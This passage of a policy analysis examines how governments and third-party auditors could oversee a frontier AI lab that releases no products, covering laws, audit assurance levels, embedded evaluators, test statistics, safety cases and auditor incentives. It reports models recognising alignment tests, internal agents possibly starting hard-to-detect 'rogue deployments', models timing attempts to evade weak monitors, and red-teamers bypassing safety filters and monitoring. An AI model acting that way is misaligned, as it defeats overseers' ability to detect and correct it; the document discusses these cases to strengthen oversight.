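In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. For a lab that never plans a release, there is no date to count the 30 days from. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration has a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

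Export controls could in principle apply to an unreleased model. If the government placed a model under these controls, a lab might need permission to send it to an office abroad, such as SSI's in Tel Aviv. US rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States as an export. This would give officials power over a secretive lab, but the public would learn nothing about safety, and the controls would have little effect on a model that stayed with American staff in Palo Alto.

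The oldest of several bills proposed in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and models on request. Kwon and Casper explain that the bill would arguably cover a lab without a product, but that its ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves its developer's custody. The department would also need to know the lab existed before it could request anything.

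Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three newer proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would add for a lab without releases:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Even if its evaluations reached an in-house model, the lab would have no fixed standard to meet.
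- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A lab could avoid that step by keeping the model to itself.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These powers would matter before release, though most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

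A plan from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would also apply before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. To limit internal deployment, he would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait could hurt a lab that uses its only model to build a better one more than a company that can earn money from customers in the meantime.

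### Objections to wider duties

The usual objection is that small companies can't afford compliance. The legislature gives this as a reason for the limits in SB 53, saying it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". If paperwork took up two of the hypothetical lab's 50 staff, it would lose 4% of its workforce, and good researchers are hard to replace. The financial burden looks much smaller, since spending $1 million a year on compliance would add about 0.25% to the cost of a $400 million training run. The objection is strong for a university group or a startup that adapts someone else's model, but weak for a lab that has raised billions to overtake its competitors.

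A more serious worry is that secrets will leak. Kwon and Casper accept that models and evaluation methods are valuable trade secrets, and that a regulator's files could reach competitors through a security breach or a public records request. They reply that banking, nuclear power and medicine faced similar problems and found ways for officials to check companies in confidence. For example, nuclear regulators have inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed plans before trials begin. SB 53 already restricts internal-use summaries to officials who need to see them.

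This reply works better for summaries than for the models themselves, because a stolen model could be dangerous and not just embarrassing for the lab. A regulator that wanted to hold or test models would first need secure facilities and expert staff, which Kwon and Casper acknowledge are complex to set up. Registration doesn't have this problem, because a form that states the size of a training run contains little worth stealing.

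Critics also suspect that leading AI companies want rules that will hold back their competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic would benefit if SSI had to wait 90 days between models. The people who design the rules also move between governments, think tanks and the companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

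None of this shows that the proposals are wrong, and the current state laws would be an unusual case of regulatory capture, since they burden Anthropic and OpenAI but exempt rivals without revenue. Suspicion of capture is more reasonable when a rule lets officials decide who may train a model, because established companies can lobby those officials. It is less reasonable when the rule is a fixed duty to register and report incidents, which would cost a newcomer little and give officials few chances to favour particular companies.

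The table shows where the hypothetical lab stood in early December 2026.

| Law or policy | Does it reach the lab? | What the lab must disclose, and to whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Partly, because of the size of its training run | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | The office reviews reports, but SB 53 sets no fine for a lab this small |
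| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No, unless it works on the model in New York | Nothing now; critical safety incidents if it did | The Department of Financial Services, again with no fine for a small lab |
| EU AI Act | No, unless it supplies or uses the model in the EU, and unclear if it only uses it there | Nothing now; possibly notification, risk information and serious incidents, to the Commission | The Commission, if it knows about the model |
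| US executive order of June 2026 | No, because it plans no release | Nothing | Nobody |

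## What can a third-party auditor establish, and with what access?

Current laws leave a lab like SSI mostly to report on itself. The lab could still show an outside auditor information it would not publish, and let the auditor report what others need to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. It defines a frontier AI audit as an independent check, using non-public information, of a developer's safety and security claims and of its practices against relevant standards.

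Several of the paper's 48 authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the industry buying more audits. The paper still openly acknowledges how much an audit can miss.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they give, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. Each level includes the access of the levels below it. The costs are loose estimates.

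| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, used remotely with some safeguards switched off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and written statements from the company | Tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, and interviews key staff |
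| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, past incidents and decisions | Repeats some of the company's own tests, attacks the safeguards at length, looks for models that hide their abilities, and compares written policy with practice |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full workings of every model; training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision the auditor asks about | Monitors models and computing use continuously, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them |
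| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, and the company's buildings and hardware at short notice | Sends in several independent teams, inspects without warning, and tries to defeat the monitoring itself |

SSI has raised enough to pay for any of these audits many times over.

The next table gives an example of what an auditor might conclude at each level, and what could still escape the audit.

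| Level | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models or training runs, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests of the model's abilities, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
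| AAL-3 | The auditor can see all major training runs, and the computing records leave no room for a hidden one above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties, and compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even if it tried to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

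At the two lower levels, the auditor largely assumes that the lab isn't lying. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the lab's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor. These audits can catch mistakes and carelessness but aren't designed to catch fraud.

Suppose a lab shows its auditor a well-behaved model but has secretly trained another, with fewer safeguards, on a separate group of chips. An AAL-1 auditor would have no reason to suspect this. An AAL-2 auditor would see records of computing use, but the lab supplies them and could leave out the secret run.

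An AAL-3 auditor would compare the lab's records with its hardware. If the lab owns 10,000 chips, it has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the recorded jobs add up to 5.5 million, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 1.7 million. This works only if the auditor knows about all the chips. AAL-4 therefore adds surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing power, and cryptographic tools that are still immature.

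Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-1 gives less protection at a lab that releases no products than at other labs, because no customer or academic could notice if the lab had misled its auditor.

### A sound finding about the wrong thing

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen:

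- The auditor examines the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company gives the model new tools, or loosens a filter, after the auditor has tested it.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat starts working as an agent over many steps.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the trained model itself easy to steal.

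One of METR's reviews at Anthropic left out a stronger model. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research. METR disclosed in a footnote to its updated review (2026) that it covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic also had by then. Anyone who heard only that independent experts had reviewed Anthropic's risks could easily have assumed that they had looked at its best model.

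An auditor is less likely to miss a riskier model at a lab with a single project. Brundage and colleagues say that an AAL-1 audit normally reveals little about a company as a whole, but they make an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides develop the audited system. SSI might be such a company, so a few weeks' work there could cover most of what matters.

An AAL-1 auditor can't confirm that the lab has only one system. Even a single project produces many saved versions of the model, some of which may have weaker safeguards or wider permissions than the one the auditor sees.

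At a company with products, an auditor can compare the model they were given with the one customers use. AAL-2 auditors would do this with statistical signatures, patterns in a model's output that help identify it. SSI has no public model, so an auditor would have to make the comparison with the model its researchers use, and SSI would control the connection to it. The auditor should therefore choose which researchers' computers to sample, and when.

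Auditors usually test a finished model shortly before release, but a lab that releases nothing may never have a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An auditor of SSI would need to check the model before staff start using it, and again as it changes.

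### What outside reviewers have found

METR has done much of the published work of this kind. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For the review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts and other materials. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

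METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again with an unredacted copy. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR thought the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests, which would make the results less reliable. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected more.

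METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who did the same work at SSI and found the same things would have to report less confidence, because nobody outside the company has used its models.

An auditor can also test a lab's precautions. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents in-house (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, but none severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 report. In October 2026, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found several new vulnerabilities.

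This type of test would suit a lab that releases no products, because it doesn't require a public version of the model. The testers also create the attacks themselves, so they don't need to catch a model misbehaving. Both companies have published a lot about safety and still had gaps in their monitoring, so it would be surprising if an untested lab had none.

METR has also tried to assess whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could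 not have made it very hard to shut down.

This report shows that an auditor can learn something important about models that nobody outside the company can use. But METR admits it did not design the exercise to hold companies firmly to account. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. The companies could also remove non-public information about themselves. METR says it wanted to keep good relations with them, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

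Governments have tested unreleased systems as well. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), non-public versions of the filters that block harmful requests and answers. The testers found several ways to bypass the filters, including some that worked on many different requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. These tests mostly concerned misuse by customers, which is not yet a problem for SSI. A government team at SSI would do better to start with how SSI monitors its own agents.

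### Evaluators who work inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe models during training and talk directly to staff. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

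A team from METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions.

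In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest commitment with public details, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors aligned and under control.

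Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will check:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke them to do so.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

These are also the right questions to ask about SSI, and an auditor could investigate all of them without any model leaving the company.

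However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which is valuable because readers can then treat the refusal as evidence. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

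Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They are taking no payment. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish each request and its outcome. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models and can report them only to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If SSI accepted an evaluator on the same terms, the evaluator couldn't publish results about any of SSI's models, because all of them are internal-only.

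OpenAI's chief executive promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four partners seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The criticism is fair, but even the narrowest of these pilots gives outsiders more access than SSI has offered.

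No lab without a released product is publicly known to have accepted an audit or an embedded evaluator. SSI may have done so under a confidentiality agreement, but an audit that nobody knows about can't reassure the public. The law won't soon change this. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028, but only for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

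### How the forecasts have held up

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues said AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The AAL-1 forecast was right, as METR's reviews show. The AAL-2 forecast was a few months too early. METR's spring assessment had the breadth of an AAL-2 audit, but it covered only a month, and companies could withdraw without saying so publicly. The closest match to AAL-2 so far is Apollo's four-month pilot, which gives Apollo access to training data, monitoring records and some staff. The pilot only began in November, so its results won't be available until 2027.

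AAL-3 now looks unlikely in early 2027. It requires an auditor who can examine any system or decision, and OpenAI still has to approve each additional thing Transluce wants to see. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But no company has granted most of this access, although doing so now would cost little.

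### How much a clean test record proves

Even with excellent access, an auditor who relies on testing faces a statistical limit. If a model fails at random on a fraction p of its tasks, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

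After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000 tasks. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out a rate that high. If each of SSI's 50 staff gave a model 100 tasks a day, at that rate it would fail five times a day, or 1,000 times in 200 days. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean tests. At $5 a test, that would cost $15 million, many times the estimated price of an AAL-2 audit.

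The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests are 100 repeats of each of 30 scenarios, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the auditor has effectively run only 30 tests, and the limit rises to about one failure in ten. The calculation further assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If the scoring program catches only half of them, the limit doubles.

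Most importantly, the tests have to resemble the model's real work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An auditor who has only seen a model behave safely in conversation knows little about how it will behave as an agent that spends hours changing code on a lab's own computers.

Clean test results are weaker evidence if the model can detect when it is being tested. Suppose it detects nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean results are then evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and the limit on its failure rate in those conditions rises to one in 100 tasks. If it detects every test, the auditor has learned nothing about how it behaves the rest of the time.

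Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, although nobody knows how much this distorts any particular result. METR had doubts about the tests of Opus 4.6 for the same reason. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control without deeper access.

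Auditors with deeper access can examine a model's internal workings, or read the records of its ordinary work, which the model is less likely to treat as a test. SSI would have such records if its researchers use a capable model every day. An auditor would probably learn more from them than from another thousand artificial tasks.

### What a safety case adds

No single test can show that a system is safe, so a lab needs to explain how its evidence fits together. A safety case does this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and engineers already write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. If SSI wanted to show that its staff could safely give a new model a million research tasks, it might argue as follows:

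1. The model never tried to evade its monitors in 3,000 realistic tests, so it would probably try on fewer than one task in 1,000.
2. The monitors caught 95% of the violations that testers planted, so they would miss about one attempt in 20.
3. At most about 50 attempts in a million tasks would therefore go unnoticed.
4. None of those could do serious harm, because the model can't reach the internet or the systems that train its successor.

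An auditor can now look for the weakest step. The third step is valid only if the monitors catch the model's own attempts as often as they catch the planted ones. A model that waited until the monitors were weak could evade them far more often than the planted attempts do. The fourth step doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, and an engineer could check it in a few days. If it holds, errors in the earlier steps matter much less.

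At AAL-2, auditors would verify most or all of a company's safety case, and at AAL-3 they would check every important part directly. Auditors also have to look for what the company left out, since the company chose the argument. In its May review, for example, METR pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

A safety case covers a particular system in a particular use, so it provides little evidence about systems that don't exist yet. In its first sabotage report, Anthropic argued that the report's conclusion would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This is reasonable when the next model closely resembles the last one. But SSI intends to build something far more capable than any existing system, and nobody can yet say what evidence would show that it was safe.

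Even conclusions about existing models go out of date quickly. METR said its finding about rogue deployments covered February and March 2026, and that it expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. An auditor at SSI could check whether the company has a rule for stopping if safety falls behind, and whether it has followed that rule so far, but not whether it will continue to.

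## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Good access lets an auditor find problems but doesn't give the auditor a reason to report them. Labs currently choose their own auditors and often pay them, so an auditor who embarrasses a lab may not be invited back.

### Why a certifier may reveal little

An honest certifier can still tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

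Suppose sellers' quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect to get. Buyers assume that a seller without a certificate has a quality of 0. The certifier announces that it will test anyone who pays 0.5 and certify everyone it tests. Buyers know this, so they expect only average quality from a certified seller and pay 0.5. A seller without a certificate would get nothing, so even the worst seller loses nothing by paying the fee. If the fee is slightly below 0.5, every seller is better off paying it. The certifier then takes almost the whole value of the market, and buyers learn nothing from its certificates.

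The certifier would earn less from a more informative certificate. If it passed only sellers above 0.5, a certificate would be worth 0.75, but only half of the sellers could get one, so it would collect an average of 0.375 per seller. If it published exact scores, sellers would pay only when their score was higher than the fee. The most profitable fee would again be 0.5, which would bring in an average of 0.25 per seller.

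Some products have negative value to buyers. If quality ranged from −1 to 1, the certifier would do best to fail every product below 0, and buyers would learn only whether a product passed. But this pass mark depends only on buyers' losses, so a product that served its buyers well but endangered everyone else would still pass.

The example relies on strong assumptions. Sellers know their own quality and can't change it. The certifier tests perfectly at no cost and keeps to its announced rule, and buyers understand that rule and assume the worst about any seller without a certificate. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets sellers choose their quality, as a lab chooses how much safety work to do. The certifier's information then gives sellers a reason to improve, but quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

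Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a seller of quality 0.9 keeps nothing after paying the fee. If a rival certifier publishes exact scores for a fee of 0.1, that seller can switch and keep 0.8. As the best sellers leave, the average quality of those still using the old certificate falls, so buyers pay them less and more of them switch.

This works only if buyers know which certifier is strict. If they treat all certificates alike, sellers will go to whichever certifier is most likely to pass them, and competition will make certificates worse. Much of the debate about private AI auditors is over whether buyers would know which ones are strict.

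*Coarse Grades*, a paper on certification, notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, typically keep exact results confidential. It also contrasts two American energy labels: the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product met a standard, and the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the expected energy use and cost. An AI certificate would tell outsiders more if a law or contract required disclosure of the figures behind it, such as the share of planted rule violations that a lab's monitors missed.

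### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been hiring private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

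*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half of the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Independent engineers visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 to the rest.

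Under the old arrangement, many of the reports were false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but properly auditing a typical textile factory should have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the samples.

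The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors can't explain the improvement, because firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at plants that had not hired them.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate this estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so those plants risked the most from an honest report. The threat was real, since the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

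Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so nobody can tell from the experiment which part mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who hopes a plant will rehire her has a reason to be lenient even if someone re-checks her readings, and an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks them. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped too, because reported pollution jumped just when the bonuses began, but the researchers didn't randomise the bonuses.

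An AI audit would be harder to re-check than a measurement of chimney emissions. Engineers who sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, but teams looking for deception in the same model may design different tests and reasonably disagree about the results. Re-checks would work best on questions with definite answers, such as whether the lab ran the tests it reported.

### Credit ratings before 2008

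Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, show what can happen when paid certifiers face little supervision. Investors originally paid for the ratings. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) recounts how the agencies switched in the 1970s to charging the organisations that issued the debt. Around the same time, US regulators began writing the ratings of a few approved agencies into financial rules. Issuers then needed a good rating to sell their debt to many banks and funds, whether or not the rating was accurate.

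The official US inquiry into the financial crisis reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those that received the grade in 2006, 83% later lost it. Leniency was one cause, but the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

Reputation did not keep the agencies strict. Clark and Hadfield cite a study of Standard & Poor's, which damaged its reputation through errors that forced it to withdraw ratings, then won back business by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. This makes sense because an agency chosen by issuers needs a good reputation with them at least as much as with investors.

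The government had little control over the agencies either. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power over them but barred it from regulating their methods. Since 2010, an office within the SEC has reviewed every approved agency each year, but its public reports don't name those that broke the rules. A threat to withdraw an agency's approval isn't very credible, because so many financial rules depend on the ratings. An AI regulator with only two or three approved auditors could have the same problem.

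### Competing designs for AI

The table compares the main proposals for AI audits. The last column gives the biggest weakness of each for a lab without releases.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own choice | The lab | The lab, a charity or the auditor | The auditor needs the lab's goodwill to be invited back |
| Government auditors | The government | Taxpayers or an industry fee | Skilled staff are scarce, and officials can become too close to the industry |
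| Licensed private regulators | The lab, from a licensed list | The lab | There may be too few labs to support several regulators |
| Voluntary independent verification | The lab, if it wants verification | Usually the lab | The lab can decline to take part |
| Assignment from a pool | A public body | The lab, through a fixed fee or levy | There are few auditors to assign |
| Insurer-paid auditors | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The lab may not need insurance |

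Most AI audits today follow the first design. Brundage and colleagues point out that labs take part voluntarily and that an assessor who wants to see future models has to stay on good terms with them. An auditor who refuses payment no longer depends on the lab for money, but she still depends on it for access to the next model.

The aircraft industry shows the risk of letting companies choose their own checkers. US manufacturers used to pay engineers to check designs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the FAA appointed the engineers and received their reports. Clark and Hadfield explain that after a change in 2004, the FAA let companies such as Boeing select and manage the checkers themselves. Government investigators later found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing this work and had reviewed only nine of them in a year. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft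 crashed in 2018 and 2019, and press reports afterwards said that Boeing managers had discouraged staff from raising safety problems.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, and that people who move between labs and audit firms wait before working on related cases. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. But the paper doesn't recommend a way to pay auditors, because there is little evidence about which method works best.

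Governments could also do the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and failures were uncertain or could hurt outsiders. All of these conditions apply to advanced AI, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's inner workings, while private firms under public oversight handle more routine checks. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Their study describes how industries divide the work, but doesn't measure whether public auditors did it better.

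Clark and Hadfield propose a market of licensed private regulators. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that could show their methods achieved them. Every company would have to hire one but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on price and convenience, and any that let standards slip to win clients would risk losing their licence.

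An international programme for medical devices already works in a similar way. Five countries accept a single audit from an approved private organisation, and officials watch some of the audits to check the auditors. By August 2018, the programme had 14 auditing organisations and 2,711 manufacturers. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say how well the programme worked. They warned that competition among auditors would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies developed a particular type of AI.

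### Connecticut's pilot

Several American states have considered a version of this idea called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, describes a market in which the state sets safety goals and expert organisations check whether AI products meet them. Virginia is studying IVOs, and Connecticut has passed a pilot.

Connecticut's legislature passed an IVO pilot twice in spring 2026. According to Connecticut OLR's *An Act Concerning the Department of Consumer Protection's Recommendations* (2026), an analysis by the legislature's research office, the second bill replaced the first version with "substantially similar provisions". Under the first version, which Connecticut OLR's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes in detail, the pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030, and the state's consumer protection commissioner can approve up to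 five IVOs.

Each applicant has to explain how it will avoid conflicts of interest. It also proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with measures and targets, which the commissioner can accept or reject. This gives the IVOs more influence over the goals than Fathom's description suggests. The commissioner can withdraw approval if an IVO's process is misleading, or if serious flaws in its methods allow a verified model to cause the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent.

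AI developers join voluntarily. In return, a developer can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it over an injury or property damage caused by its model. It can't do so in cases brought by the state, or if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. These limits are reasonable, but SSI has very little reason to apply, because a company whose model has no outside users is much less likely to face such a lawsuit.

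### The dispute over self-chosen certifiers

The main case against this model comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that IVOs would repeat the mistake of the rating agencies. An IVO that needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can shop around for a lenient one. The problem gets worse if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, as it would have under a failed California bill, because the developer then needs to do only what earns the certificate.

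Supporters answer that the government can revoke the licence of a lenient certifier. Weil replies that to do this well, the government would need enough expertise to second-guess the certifier's technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If it had both, it would have much less reason to outsource the checking.

The best response to Weil is that supervising auditors takes fewer people than doing every audit. Clark and Hadfield imagine a government overseeing perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Competing regulators would also have a reason to expose a rival that cheated. The Gujarat experiment gives some support to the staffing argument, because engineers re-checked only a fifth of the readings and reporting still improved greatly. But it supports Weil's objection just as much, since the plants in the reformed group could no longer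 choose their auditors.

The savings would also be small for the most advanced AI. There are about ten leading labs, so a government that supervised five private regulators would not have many fewer organisations to watch. It would also struggle to judge those regulators by results. Officials can judge car safety by counting accidents, but a regulator that had approved a dangerous AI model might have a perfect record until the model caused a disaster.

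Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay and people generally trust. Weil points out that fire insurers, who lost money if it misjudged a product, backed it when it began in 1894. He thinks it still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones at risk of electrocution, so they care whether it carries the laboratory's mark. But a rogue AI system could attack people who had never heard of its developer.

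Weil would therefore require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers choose and pay the auditors, because an insurer that accepts a flattering report may have to pay for the damage later. He accepts that this incentive weakens for catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover, and wants public oversight of those risks. Those risks matter most with SSI, so insurers shouldn't be the only ones who choose its auditor.

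### A lab with few possible auditors and no customers

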